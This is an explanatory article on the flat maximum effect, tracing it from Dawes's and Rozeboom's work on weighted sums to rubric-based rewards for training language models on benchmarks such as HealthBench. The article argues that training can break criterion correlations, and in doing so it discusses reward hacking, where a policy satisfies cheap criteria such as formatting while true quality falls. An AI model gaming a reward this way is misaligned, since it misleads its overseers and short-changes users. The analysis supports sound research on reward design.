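# The flat maximum effect on criterion weights under optimization pressure

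## Scores built from weighted criteria, and training against them

The flat maximum effect is a finding from statistics and psychology that, when a score adds together several positively correlated measures, weights far from the best ones often give nearly the best result. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, now build such scores from checklists and train models to raise them. A model in training can change its responses to suit the score, and it is an open question whether the choice of weights still matters so little when it does.

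### Rubrics and the weighted sum

A rubric is a list of criteria for judging a piece of work, usually with each criterion weighted by importance. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) distinguishes holistic rubrics, which yield one overall grade, from analytic rubrics, in which a grader scores each criterion separately and then combines the results. The rubrics discussed here are analytic, and the grader usually marks each criterion as met or not met.

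Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they have had crushing chest pain for an hour. A rubric for the reply might have three criteria: it sends the person to emergency care (weight 5), reminds them to drink water (weight 1), and is clearly formatted (weight 1). A reply that only sends the person to emergency care gets 5 of 7 points, or 0.71, while a clearly formatted reply that recommends water but never mentions emergency care gets 2 of 7, or 0.29.

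This is a weighted sum. Write $c_j$ for the mark on criterion $j$ (1 if the response meets it, 0 if not) and $w_j$ for its weight. The score is

$$s = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) gives the weighted sum of criterion scores as the basic form of a rubric reward. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) divides this sum by the total weight, so that a prompt with 7 criteria and a prompt with 20 are scored on the same scale.

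Some criteria describe faults and carry negative weights. HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, uses points from −10 to +10. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reproduces three criteria from the HealthBench rubric for a person whose neck hurts from leaning over a phone: 9 points for instruction on relieving the strain and improving posture, 6 points for advice to text less and call more, and −5 for failing to recommend professional help if headaches, tingling or weakness get worse. On these three criteria alone, a response that gives only the posture instruction scores 9 − 5 = 4 of 15 possible points, or 0.27. Adding the advice to seek professional help raises the score to 0.60, while adding the texting advice instead raises it to 0.67.

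Scoring rules handle negative weights differently. HealthBench divides a response's total by the positive points only, and the scoring procedure in *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) then clips the result to between 0 and 1, so all responses with negative totals tie at zero. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give credit for each fault a response avoids and divide by the sum of the weights' absolute values. Without clipping, the two rules rank responses to the same prompt identically, because each only shifts and rescales the same total.

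Real rubrics are longer than the chest-pain example. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) graded Google's AI-written search summaries against HealthBench criteria and used a median of 12 criteria per summary, ranging from 2 to 48. HealthBench reuses some criteria across conversations, including emergency referral.

### Correlation

Two criteria are positively correlated across a set of responses when the responses that meet one are more likely than the rest to meet the other. The correlation coefficient measures this on a scale from −1 to +1. Suppose that, of 100 replies to the chest-pain message, 50 contain the referral and 50 have clear formatting. The coefficient is 0.6 if 40 replies do both, 0 if 25 do (the number expected by chance), and −0.6 if only 10 do. One would expect positive values when the replies come from writers of differing ability, since a capable writer tends to get several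 things right at once. The coefficient depends on the set of replies as well as the criteria, so the same two criteria can have a coefficient of 0.6 in one set and −0.6 in another.

### How experts choose the numbers

Experts mostly set weights by judgment, on a short scale. For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), 182 legal and finance professionals wrote rubrics for 1,100 questions. They gave each criterion one of six labels, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and then chose a whole number from that label's range: 8 to 10 for critically important, 4 to 7 for important, 1 to 3 for slightly important, and the same ranges below zero for faults. *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) converts experts' labels into 4 points for critical, 3 for major, 2 for minor and 1 for additional. *PanCanBench* (2026), a benchmark on pancreatic cancer, instructs rubric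 writers to allot up to 10 points according to clinical and informational importance.

Labeling a criterion "essential" or "optional" does not determine its numerical weight, and the ratios vary between rubrics. The most important criteria count 4 times as much as the least important ones in ProfBench, and up to 10 times as much in PRBench. Gunjal and colleagues used 1.0 for "essential" and 0.3 for "optional", a ratio of about 3.3, with 0.7 for "important" and 0.9 for avoiding a "pitfall". They chose these numbers by hand, but a language model wrote the criteria and picked the labels. In *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a benchmark of financial spreadsheets with 129 criteria, finance experts set the constants "by judgment", and the weights range from 0.08% of the total for the right file extension to 10.36% for an accurate final calculation.

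An expert can also set weights unintentionally by writing several criteria about one point. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where a less informative answer wins under equal weights because its single recommendation satisfies three overlapping criteria. The spreadsheet benchmark partly guards against this by fixing the total weight of each category of criteria, however many apply to a task.

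None of these procedures fits the weights to an outcome, meaning the thing that a good score is supposed to predict. For the chest-pain rubric, an outcome might be whether the person reached a hospital in time. Fitting would mean collecting many replies, along with what happened after each, and solving for the weights that best predict it. In PRBench's quality check, an independent expert marked each criterion as valid or not and agreed 93.9% of the time, but this measures agreement among experts rather than prediction. Rao and Callison-Burch did use regression, on a college chemistry exam, to recover unstated weights from the scores that teaching assistants had given. The recovered weights were close to whole numbers and reproduced the scores almost exactly on three of the four questions. This shows which weights the assistants had in mind, but not whether those weights were good.

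*GAPS* (2025), a rival medical benchmark, criticizes HealthBench for weighting its items without a transparent rationale. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, treat weights as a testable claim about relative importance. They compared the weights in rubrics by human experts with a panel's votes on which criteria were essential. In 10 of 48 rubrics, the criteria with larger weights tended to be the ones the panel judged less essential. GPT-5.5 played all five expert personas on the panel, so the disagreement is between human experts and a simulated panel, and either could be wrong.

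Researchers also learn weights from preference data, derive them from the correlations among criteria, or adapt them during training (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*). Yang and colleagues compute weights from a language model's pairwise comparisons of the criteria.

### Training on a rubric

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and reward. The model being trained is called the policy. It takes a prompt and produces a response with some randomness, so the same prompt can yield different responses. Training on a rubric repeats a short cycle.

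1. The policy writes several responses to the same prompt. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16.
2. Another language model, the training judge, reads each response and marks which criteria it meets.
3. A program computes the weighted sum, which becomes the reward for that response.
4. The training algorithm compares each reward with the average of the group and adjusts the policy, so that responses above the average become more likely and responses below it less likely.

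The usual algorithm for the last step is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It compares responses only within their group, so it can reinforce a low-scoring response if the others in the group scored lower. Here is an invented group of four replies to the chest-pain message, scored once with the expert's weights and once with equal weights.

| Reply | Criteria met | Score, weights 5/1/1 | Against group average | Score, equal weights | Against group average |
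|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | referral | 0.71 | +0.18 | 0.33 | −0.25 |
| B | water, formatting | 0.29 | −0.25 | 0.67 | +0.08 |
| C | all three | 1.00 | +0.46 | 1.00 | +0.42 |
| D | formatting | 0.14 | −0.39 | 0.33 | −0.25 |

With weights of 5, 1 and 1, training pushes the policy toward A and C, the two replies that send the person to hospital. With equal weights, it pushes the policy toward C and B, and away from A. The weights change the ranking because some replies meet criteria that higher-scoring replies miss. If each better reply had met all the criteria the worse ones met, plus at least one more, any positive weights would have ranked the four replies in the same order.

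Developers usually add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, as Shan and Shao note, which limits how far the policy can go to raise its score. In the training runs of Mahmoud and colleagues, the policy saw the prompt but not the rubric, so it had to learn whatever tended to earn reinforcement across thousands of prompts, each with its own criteria.

### The training judge and the reference evaluation

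The reward depends on the judge's marks, and judges make mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues compared candidate judges with the majority vote of three stronger models on 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the vote on about 92% of criteria in both domains. GPT-4o-mini, which is much cheaper to run, agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science. In science, it credited a criterion that the panel rejected in 19.8% of cases.

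Such errors change the effective weights in training. Fan and colleagues define a criterion's gain as the judge's average mark for responses that truly satisfy it minus its average mark for responses that do not. They show that satisfying a criterion changes the expected reward in proportion to its stated weight multiplied by its gain. For example, if a criterion requires a referral and the judge credits 80% of replies that contain one and 20% of those that don't, the gain is 0.6, and a stated weight of 5 works like a weight of 3. With yes-or-no verdicts from a small judge model, they measured an average gain of 0.71, with considerable variation across criteria.

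Reward can rise during training because the responses are getting better or because the judge is wrongly giving them higher scores. To tell these apart, researchers need a reference evaluation, which is a stronger or independent assessment of the same responses that is not used to train the policy. Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and counted a criterion as met only when all three agreed that it was. They call the panel a stronger reference, not ground truth. Its members agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another.

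That panel applied the same rubric with the same weights, so it could catch a careless judge but not a badly weighted rubric. Checking the weights requires an assessment made without the rubric, such as having a human or model judge compare two responses on overall quality. Mahmoud and colleagues also ran such comparisons, with the same class of models.

Experts often don't set the weights in such experiments. Gunjal and colleagues used language models with access to reference answers to generate their main rubrics, and Mahmoud and colleagues took their training rubrics from an automated collection. These runs provide evidence about expert weights only to the extent that their rubrics resemble those written by experts.

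### Ranking responses and shaping them

A rubric score can be used to rank existing responses, for instance to compare chatbots or pick good examples for a dataset, or as the reward in training, where it shapes the responses a model learns to give. Yang and colleagues list both uses and illustrate how weights can go wrong in ranking. In their example, the prompt is to name the capital of France, and equal weights rank a wrong answer with a heading and a friendly closing above a response that correctly answers Paris.

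When the score only ranks responses, this mistake affects two fixed texts, and how often it happens depends on how often models write friendly, well-formatted wrong answers. In training, the mistake makes the policy a little more likely to write the wrong answer with the heading, so the next group of responses to be ranked contains more answers like it. The weights therefore partly determine which responses they are applied to, and a correlation measured before training may no longer hold afterwards.

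### The argument in four premises

This gives an argument against relying on the flat maximum effect when a rubric becomes a reward:

1. Weights matter little when the criteria are positively correlated across the responses in question.
2. Training removes that correlation, because a policy can learn to satisfy cheap criteria, such as clear formatting, without the valuable ones.
3. Once the correlation is gone, the weights matter.
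4. Experts' weights, which nobody fitted to outcomes, can then be exploited: the policy can raise its score while the true quality of its responses falls.

The premises need separate support. The third, that weights matter without positive correlation, does not follow from their mattering little with it, since something else might keep the ranking stable. Training could raise scores on the easy and the valuable criteria together and leave the correlation unchanged. A weight can also be wrong without being exploitable. In the chest-pain rubric, water and formatting together bring 2 points and cannot make up for a missing referral worth 5. If the right weight for the referral were 20, the rubric's weight of 5 would be wrong, but those 2 points still could not make up for the missing referral. With nine more criteria worth 1 point each, for a rubric of the median length mentioned above, a reply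 with no referral can score 11 of 16 points, while a reply with only the referral scores 5.

Each premise needs its own test, and the sections that follow take them up starting with the mathematics of correlated sums.

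## What the flat maximum effect says and why it holds

The first premise of the argument is that weights matter little when criteria are positively correlated. In 1938 the statistician S. S. Wilks proved that, given enough positively correlated variables, almost any two sets of positive weights produce nearly the same sum. His theorem compared these sums only with each other, not with an outcome.

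Psychologists reached the effect another way, by comparing formulas with experts. Research since the 1950s had found that a weighted sum of test scores usually predicts an outcome, such as a diagnosis, better than a clinician who sees the same scores. A weighted sum also does better than the clinician when its weights are fitted to the clinician's own judgments. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, had earlier explained this by supposing that the formula keeps the expert's valid principles and leaves out fatigue and boredom. To check, he had an assistant build 10,000 formulas with random weights for each data set. The assistant oriented each predictor so that higher values pointed to a higher outcome, then weighted it by the absolute value of a number drawn from a normal distribution.

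Dawes and Corrigan published the comparison in 1974, and Dawes tabulated it again in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). The numbers are correlations with the outcome.

| Outcome | Experts | Formula imitating the expert | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases | Best possible weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
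| Illinois grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Illinois grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Value of an ellipse | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – | 0.97 |

In the first row, 29 clinical psychologists judged 861 psychiatric patients from eleven personality scores. In the next two rows, graduate students at two universities predicted the first-year grades of 90 psychology students from ten measures. The fourth row compares an admissions committee's ratings with what the faculty later thought of the students. In the last, people estimated values that experimenters had computed from an ellipse's size, eccentricity and grayness. The experimenters multiplied the three features together in pairs rather than adding them with weights, but an equally weighted sum still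 correlated 0.97 with the values.

Random weights beat the formulas that imitated experts in three of the five comparisons and fell slightly short in the other two. Equal weights beat both every time. They were bound to beat the average random formula, for a reason that Dawes gives in a footnote. Suppose $M$ formulas have an average correlation of $\bar{r}_y$ with the outcome and of $\bar{r}$ with one another. If their outputs are standardized (rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1), the average of those outputs correlates with the outcome at

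$$\frac{M\,\bar{r}_y}{\sqrt{M + M(M-1)\,\bar{r}}} \;\geq\; \bar{r}_y$$

because $\bar{r}$ cannot exceed 1. Averaging thousands of random formulas evens out their weights, so the average formula is the equal-weight one.

The name comes from von Winterfeldt and Edwards, psychologists of decision making, who described such problems as having a "flat maximum" because the quality of the prediction changes little near the best weights. Researchers trying to identify the right model of human judgment regarded the flatness as a nuisance, since rival models fitted the data equally well. Lovie and Lovie, in *The Flat Maximum Effect and Linear Scoring Models for Prediction* (1986), argued that it was useful because a bank scoring loan applicants or a clinic predicting sudden infant death can choose, from several scoring systems that perform alike, the one that is cheapest to build and easiest to use.

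### Three claims under one name

"The weights don't matter" can mean that two sets of weights give similar scores, that they predict an outcome about equally well, or that they lead to the same decisions. Wilks's theorem is about similar scores, Dawes's table is about prediction, and a university choosing students cares whether the same students get in.

Two formulas can predict an outcome equally well without producing similar scores. If two uncorrelated predictors each correlate 0.5 with the outcome, a formula that uses only the first predicts exactly as well as one that uses only the second. But the two formulas' scores are uncorrelated, so they would admit different students.

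### Why the scores are similar

The smallest example has two items, $X$ and $Y$, each with variance 1 and with correlation $\rho$ between them. One person scores them as $X + 2Y$ and another as $2X + Y$. The correlation between the two scores is

$$\frac{4 + 5\rho}{5 + 4\rho}$$

which is 0.80 for uncorrelated items, the figure Dawes gives, and 0.93 at $\rho = 0.5$. The two people disagree by a factor of four about the relative importance of the items and still produce similar scores.

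*Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (Hand, 2006) gives a bound for any number of items. Let $x_1, \dots, x_k$ be standardized items and $r_{ij}$ the correlation between items $i$ and $j$. Let $A = \sum_i w_i x_i$ be a weighted sum with non-negative weights that add up to 1, and let $E = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i x_i$ be the equal-weight sum. Let $a_j$ be the average of row $j$ of the correlation matrix, including the 1 on the diagonal.

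1. The covariance of $A$ and $E$ is $\frac{1}{k}\sum_i\sum_j w_j r_{ij}$, which equals $\sum_j w_j a_j$.
2. That is a weighted average of the row averages, so it is at least as large as the smallest of them, $a_{\min}$.
3. The variance of $A$ is $\sum_i\sum_j w_i w_j r_{ij}$. No correlation exceeds 1, so the variance is at most $\sum_i\sum_j w_i w_j = 1$. The same goes for $E$.
4. The correlation is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, neither of which exceeds 1. As long as $a_{\min}$ is not negative, the division cannot make the result smaller, and so the correlation between $A$ and $E$ is at least $a_{\min}$.

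For three items with pairwise correlations of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, the rows of the correlation matrix average 0.70, 0.67 and 0.63. Any set of non-negative weights therefore gives scores that correlate at least 0.63 with the equal-weight scores.

The bound is loose because it must cover extreme weights, including all the weight on one item. When every pair of items has the same correlation $\rho$, the exact value is easy to find. The covariance of $A$ and $E$ is $(1+(k-1)\rho)/k$, which is also the variance of $E$, and the variance of $A$ is $\rho + (1-\rho)\sum_i w_i^2$. Dividing gives

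$$r(A,E) = \sqrt{\frac{1+(k-1)\rho}{k\left[\rho+(1-\rho)\sum_i w_i^2\right]}}$$

If ten items have weights proportional to the integers 1 to 10, dividing by their total of 55 gives weights whose squares sum to 385/3025, or 0.127. At $\rho = 0.5$, the variance of $E$ is 0.55, the variance of $A$ is 0.564, and the correlation is the square root of 0.55/0.564, or 0.99. The bound for this case is only 0.55.

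| Correlation between items | Weights 1 to 10 against equal weights | One weight of 10 and nine of 1 against equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| 0 | 0.89 | 0.58 |
| −0.05 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| −0.1 | 0.50 | 0.21 |

The values in the middle column fall fastest when the correlation drops below zero. The evenly spread weights lose about 0.10 when the correlation falls to zero, and almost another 0.40 when it falls to −0.1. Ten items cannot all correlate with one another much below −0.1, because the variance of their sum reaches zero at −1/9.

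The weights matter so little because correlated items can substitute for one another. At $\rho = 0.5$, the item with weight 10 correlates 0.79 with the total and the item with weight 1 correlates 0.68. The item with weight 1 adds little to the total itself, but it tends to rise and fall with the nine others. If the items were uncorrelated, these correlations would be 0.51 and 0.05, about the same ten-to-one ratio as the weights.

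Rozeboom (1979), in *Sensitivity of a Linear Composite of Predictor Items to Differential Item Weighting*, reduces this to two quantities. Let $v$ be the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean, and let $\alpha$ be Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of how well the items of a test hang together. Alpha rises with the average correlation between items and with their number. Then approximately

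$$r(A,E)^2 = \frac{1}{1 + v^2(1-\alpha)}$$

and the approximation is exact when all the correlations are equal. The right-hand column of the table is lower because one dominant weight makes $v^2$ about 2, against 0.27 for the weights from 1 to 10. Rubrics with one critical criterion and many minor ones are of this kind, so even among correlated criteria they have less of the protection than a rubric with evenly spread weights. Adding criteria helps only if they are positively correlated. At zero correlation, alpha stays at zero however many there are.

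Rozeboom also warns that alpha can mislead when the items form separate groups. Suppose five criteria concern medical substance and five concern presentation, with a correlation of 0.6 within each group and none between the groups. Alpha is a respectable 0.78. If each substance criterion has a weight of 9 and each presentation criterion a weight of 1, the formula predicts that the weighted total will correlate 0.94 with the equally weighted total, but the true correlation is 0.78. The formula is wrong here because the two groups vary independently and equally strongly, and the weights differ only between the groups. For such cases Rozeboom replaces $1-\alpha$ with a worst-case figure, roughly the strength of the second independent pattern in the items relative to the first, which is 1 in this example.

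### Stated weight and effective weight

The formulas so far assume standardized items, but a rubric adds up raw marks of 0 and 1. If a share $p$ of responses meets a criterion, its mark has variance $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when half of the responses meet it and about 0.02 when 98% do. A criterion that almost every response meets adds the same amount to almost every score, so it hardly affects the ranking, whatever its weight.

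Psychologists therefore distinguish a stated weight from an effective one. Stanley and Wang defined the effective weight of an item in the late 1960s as the covariance between the weighted item and the total, divided by the variance of the total:

$$\varepsilon_i = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(w_i x_i,\, y)}{\mathrm{var}(y)}, \qquad y = \sum_i w_i x_i$$

The effective weights of all items add up to 1. In the chest-pain rubric, the emergency referral has a weight of 5, and water and formatting have weights of 1 each. If the three are uncorrelated and half of the replies meet each criterion, the referral has an effective weight of 0.93. If 98% of the replies contain the referral while the other two stay at half, its effective weight drops to about 0.5, and water and formatting get about a quarter each, even though the expert's weights are the same.

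Correlations shift effective weights too. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, imagine a dean who scores faculty members on publications, teaching and administration, all standardized and equally weighted. Teaching and administration correlate at 0.7 and neither correlates with publications, so publications have an effective weight of 0.23 and the other two 0.39 each. Paruolo and his coauthors prefer to measure importance by the squared correlation between an item and the total, partly because effective weights can be negative. On that measure, teaching counts almost three times as much as publications. They examined six published indices, including the Human Development Index and two university rankings, and found that stated weights hardly ever matched real importance. Often no set of non-negative weights could have produced the importance the developers had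 announced.

Beauducel and Kock (2026), in *Purely analytic composites*, compute weights that give each criterion its intended influence on the total by multiplying the intended weights by the inverse of the correlation matrix. The dean would weight teaching and administration at 0.59 each for every 1 on publications, and all three would then correlate equally with the total. In their simulation, two of five items had a weight of 2 and the others a weight of 1, so the heavier items should have shared four times as much variance with the total as the others. They did when the correlations between items were nearly alike, but not when the correlations varied widely. The correction depends on a correlation matrix from a particular set of cases, so weights corrected on ordinary responses would need correcting again if training changed how often criteria occur together.

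### From similar scores to similar predictions

Suppose the best weighted sum of a set of items correlates 0.60 with the outcome. Rozeboom shows that any other weighted sum of those items correlates with the outcome at 0.60 times its correlation with the best sum, because the part of the outcome that the best sum leaves unexplained is uncorrelated with every item. If the best weights run from 1 to 10, equal weights give a correlation with the outcome of 0.59 when the items correlate at 0.5 with each other, and 0.53 when they are uncorrelated.

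The rule requires starting from the best weights, and expert weights may be far from them. If two sums correlate at 0.99 and neither is the best, one could correlate 0.50 with the outcome and the other anywhere between 0.37 and 0.62. The extremes arise when the outcome depends heavily on the small part in which the two sums differ. In the chest-pain case, whether the person gets to hospital in time could depend on the referral alone, and a sum that gives the referral extra weight could then predict noticeably better than a sum that looks almost the same. Hogarth and Karelaia derived when fitted and equal weights should differ in predictive ability. The key factors they identify accordingly include how much the individual predictors vary in how well they track the outcome, and how strongly the predictors correlate with one another.

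Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, explains the flat maximum with a simple example. Suppose a single standardized predictor has a true weight of 0.9, so it explains 81% of the variance in a standardized outcome. Using a wrong weight reduces the explained variance by the square of the error, so any weight from 0.8 to 1.0 loses at most 1% of the total variance.

With several predictors, the loss also includes a term for each pair, equal to twice the product of their weight errors times the correlation between the predictors. Suppose one predictor's weight is too high by 0.2 and another's is too low by 0.2. The loss is $0.08(1-\rho)$, which is 0.08 for uncorrelated predictors and 0.04 at $\rho = 0.5$. Correlation reduces the loss here because the extra credit for the first predictor partly replaces the missing credit for the second. If both weights are too high by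 the same amount, correlation increases the loss, but part of that error only rescales the score without changing the ranking.

From this arithmetic Wainer derived an "equal weights theorem" for $k$ uncorrelated standardized predictors whose true weights are spread uniformly between 0.25 and 0.75. According to the theorem, replacing every weight with 0.5 gives an expected loss below $k/96$ of the variance. J. E. Laughlin published a correction in 1978. The printed proof averages the squared error without dividing by the width of the interval, so its result is too small by a factor of two. The mean squared distance from the middle of an interval of width 0.5 is $0.5^2/12 = 1/48$, so the expected loss is $k/48$.

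Rozeboom raised a more serious objection, that the theorem's assumptions can hold only if there are at most three predictors. When standardized predictors are uncorrelated, the squares of their true weights add up to the share of variance they explain, which cannot exceed 1. Weights that average 0.5 and differ from one another have squares averaging more than 0.25, so four of them would have to explain more than 100% of the variance. With three predictors, the expected loss is 3/48, about 6% of the variance, and the predictors must explain more than 75% of the variance. The best weights for the Illinois grades explained less than half, using ten predictors. Rozeboom called the relevance of Wainer's assumptions to practical prediction "almost nil". Extending the theorem to a rubric of 12 criteria would require changing the assumed range of weights, which Rozeboom notes would have to shrink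 as predictors are added.

The objection invalidates the theorem but not the flat maximum effect itself. The exact formula for equally correlated items does not use Wainer's interval, and Rozeboom's own approximation supports a milder version of the claim. For 20 items with an average correlation of 0.2 and $v^2$ below 0.5, he estimates that the expected squared correlation between weighted and unweighted sums is above 0.92.

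### Small samples

Equal weights also have an advantage because better weights are hard to estimate. In the Illinois data, predictions using the best weights for the 90 students correlated 0.69 with their grades, but weights fitted on some students and tested on others reached only 0.57, below the 0.60 of equal weights. The data had nine students per predictor, and Dawes says fitted weights need 15 or 20 to reliably beat equal weights. Wainer explains that fitted weights can do worse because fitting picks up accidents of the sample that are absent from the next one, and because a few unusual cases can pull the estimates far from their true values. Equal weights avoid both problems because they aren't estimated from the data.

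This sampling argument is separate from flatness. It weakens as data accumulate, because the fitted weights approach the best ones, but flatness would remain even if we knew the best weights exactly. Wainer emphasizes this, since his theorem assumes the true weights are known.

Both arguments fail in the psychiatric data. With 861 patients and eleven scores, there were 78 patients per score, and the fitted weights kept their full correlation of 0.46 on new cases, while equal weights reached only 0.34. One possible reason is the direction of the scores. Dawes notes that patients are more likely to be psychotic the higher they score on schizophrenia and paranoia and the lower they score on depression. If patients who score high on one scale tend to score high on the others, then reversing the depression scale, so that higher values indicate psychosis, makes it correlate negatively with the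 other two. The positive correlation that protects equal weights would then be partly missing.

The sampling argument has little bearing on expert-written rubrics, because the weights in them were not fitted to outcomes and so contain no sampling error for equal weights to avoid. The case for replacing them with equal weights has to depend on flatness or on a reason to distrust the experts.

### From similar scores to similar decisions

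In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models*, Dawes defends the correlation coefficient as a yardstick because most social choices involve picking the best of a set, and correlation reflects ranks well. In *In Top-Down Decisions, Weighting Variables does Not Matter*, Ree, Carretta and Earles (1998) go further and argue that weights do not matter when an organization selects from the top of a list, because changing them barely changes the order.

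If two scores follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $r$, the chance that they rank two randomly chosen cases in opposite orders is $\arccos(r)/\pi$. When one score uses weights of 1 to 10 and the other uses equal weights, they disagree on 5% of pairs at an inter-item correlation of 0.5, 15% at zero, and 33% at −0.1. A group of 16 responses, the size that Gunjal and colleagues used in training, contains 120 pairs, so on average about 6, 18 or 40 of them would switch order. Only training runs with altered weights can measure how much these reversals affect the trained policy.

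A correlation of 0.99 across all cases is also weak evidence about a choice among a few close contenders. Stillwell and Edwards examined one reason the contenders differ from the full set. Once options that are worse than another option on every criterion are discarded, Wainer's conditions must hold for the options that remain, and the choice becomes sensitive to the weights.

When criteria correlate positively, their weights usually don't need to be precise. Rozeboom concluded that "second-digit precision in item weighting is generally a waste of effort". PRBench's scale, for example, has labels that cover weights of 1 to 3, 4 to 7 and 8 to 10. If we replace each weight in the earlier example of ten items weighted 1 to 10 with the middle of its label's range (2, 5.5 or 9), the new scores correlate above 0.99 with the old ones when the items correlate at 0.5. The correlation between old and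 new scores is still 0.99 when the items are uncorrelated, and 0.96 when they correlate at −0.1. PRBench's experts could therefore have chosen only a label for each criterion with little effect on the scores, even if the criteria were uncorrelated.

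## When weights matter in data nobody is gaming

The flat maximum holds only when a score's items are positively correlated, and by 1976 decision analysts were pointing out that in many ordinary decisions they are not. These analysts help people choose among options such as cars or job applicants. They often use the same weighted sum as Dawes, but to find the single best option rather than to predict well for every case. McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, accepted the theorems about equal weights but argued that they rarely apply to such choices.

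### Choosing among the options that remain

One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. No set of positive weights puts a dominated option first, so the choice is among the undominated options. Among those, any option that is better than another on one attribute must be worse on some other attribute, and the attributes tend to be negatively correlated.

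Suppose six people apply for a job, and an employer scores each from 0 to 10 on a technical test and an interview. The last three columns show the weighted average under three sets of weights.

| Applicant | Test | Interview | Equal weights | Test counts triple | Interview counts triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 5 | 7.0 | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| B | 7 | 8 | 7.5 | 7.25 | 7.75 |
| C | 5 | 9 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 8.0 |
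| D | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| E | 3 | 4 | 3.5 | 3.25 | 3.75 |
| F | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Across all six applicants, the test and the interview correlate at 0.50, and the equal-weight averages correlate at 0.96 with the averages that triple the test's weight, so by that measure the weights hardly matter. But B dominates D, E and F, so the choice is among A, B and C. Among those three, the test and the interview correlate at −0.96, the two sets of averages correlate at only 0.14, and each set of weights picks a different winner. If the test deserves triple weight, hiring B instead of A loses 9% of the value, and hiring C loses 25%.

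McClelland cites two reasons, from a 1976 report by Newman, Seaver and Edwards, to expect negative correlations in almost every such decision. First, getting more of one attribute often means accepting less of another, as when a faster way to get to work is more expensive. Second, even when attributes are positively correlated across all the options, as test scores and college grades are among applicants to graduate school, removing the dominated options leaves ones that are better on one attribute and worse on another.

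To estimate how negative the correlations get, he modeled the remaining options as points on the curve $x_1^a + x_2^a = 1$. At $a = 1$ the curve is a straight line, and every gain on one attribute comes with an equal loss on the other. Larger values of $a$ make the trade-off milder. The correlation along the curve is −1 at $a = 1$ and −0.93 at $a = 2$. It is still −0.73 at $a = 8$, where the decision is nearly trivial because one option scores 0.92 on both attributes. Real cases fell in the same range. Quality and cost, both scored so that higher was better, correlated at −0.87 among eight non-dominated cars, and two desirable properties of police ammunition correlated at −0.98.

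When two attributes have a correlation of −0.93 and true weights of 0.75 and 0.25, equal weights account for only 12% of the variance in the true values. At that correlation, putting all the weight on the more important attribute approximates the true values better than equal weights do whenever that attribute's true weight is above 0.58.

With more attributes, a gain on one can come with small losses on several others, so the correlation between any two is weaker. If all $k$ attributes correlate equally, the correlation cannot fall below $-1/(k-1)$, which is −0.14 for eight attributes. In McClelland's simulations, the average correlation came close to that limit whatever the shape of the trade-off. When a Massachusetts school board compared six ways of dividing a fixed budget among four programs, the average correlation was −0.33, about the limit for four attributes. Even small negative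 correlations are enough to make the choice of weights matter, as in the earlier example of ten items correlating at −0.1.

Correlation is still an indirect measure when the aim is to pick one option, so McClelland calculated the true value of the option that the wrong weights select as a fraction of the best option's true value. On the curve with $a = 2$ and true weights of 0.75 and 0.25, equal weights keep 90% of the best option's value, and swapping the two weights keeps 60%. Any estimate of the smaller weight between 0.1 and 0.4 keeps at least 95%. Ranking the criteria correctly therefore matters much more than getting the sizes of the weights right.

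J. Robert Newman of the University of Southern California had found the same with real weights. *Differential Weighting in Multi-Attribute Utility Measurement* (1976) applied the Automobile Club of Southern California's weights for 11 attributes to 24 cars. McClelland reports that equal weights selected a car worth 59 on the club's scale, 13% less than the 68 for the club's own choice. Weights based only on the club's ranking of the attributes (11 for the most important, 10 for the next, and so on) selected the same car as the club's exact weights. Newman wrote a series of reports on when unequal weights are worth using, including *Differential Weighting for Prediction and Decision-Making Studies* (1977), which examined a different way of fitting weights to data.

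When few options remain, a small change in weight either leaves the choice the same or switches it to another option. In the ammunition case, a panel of experts rated 80 bullets on stopping power and on avoiding severe injury, and only three could come first, whatever the weights. The choice changes when the weight on stopping power passes 0.33 and again when it passes 0.54. If the true weight is 0.7, using equal weights leads to a bullet that scores 65% as high as the best one.

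A developer makes this kind of choice when picking the best of several responses for a dataset. Training with GRPO differs somewhat because dominated responses in a group also affect the update.

### Other conditions that make weights matter

Negative correlation is the best-studied exception, but weights can also matter when the items are positively correlated or unrelated. For each example, the table below shows the correlation between the total the designer intends and the actual total.

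| Condition | Example | Items correlate at 0.5 | Items uncorrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
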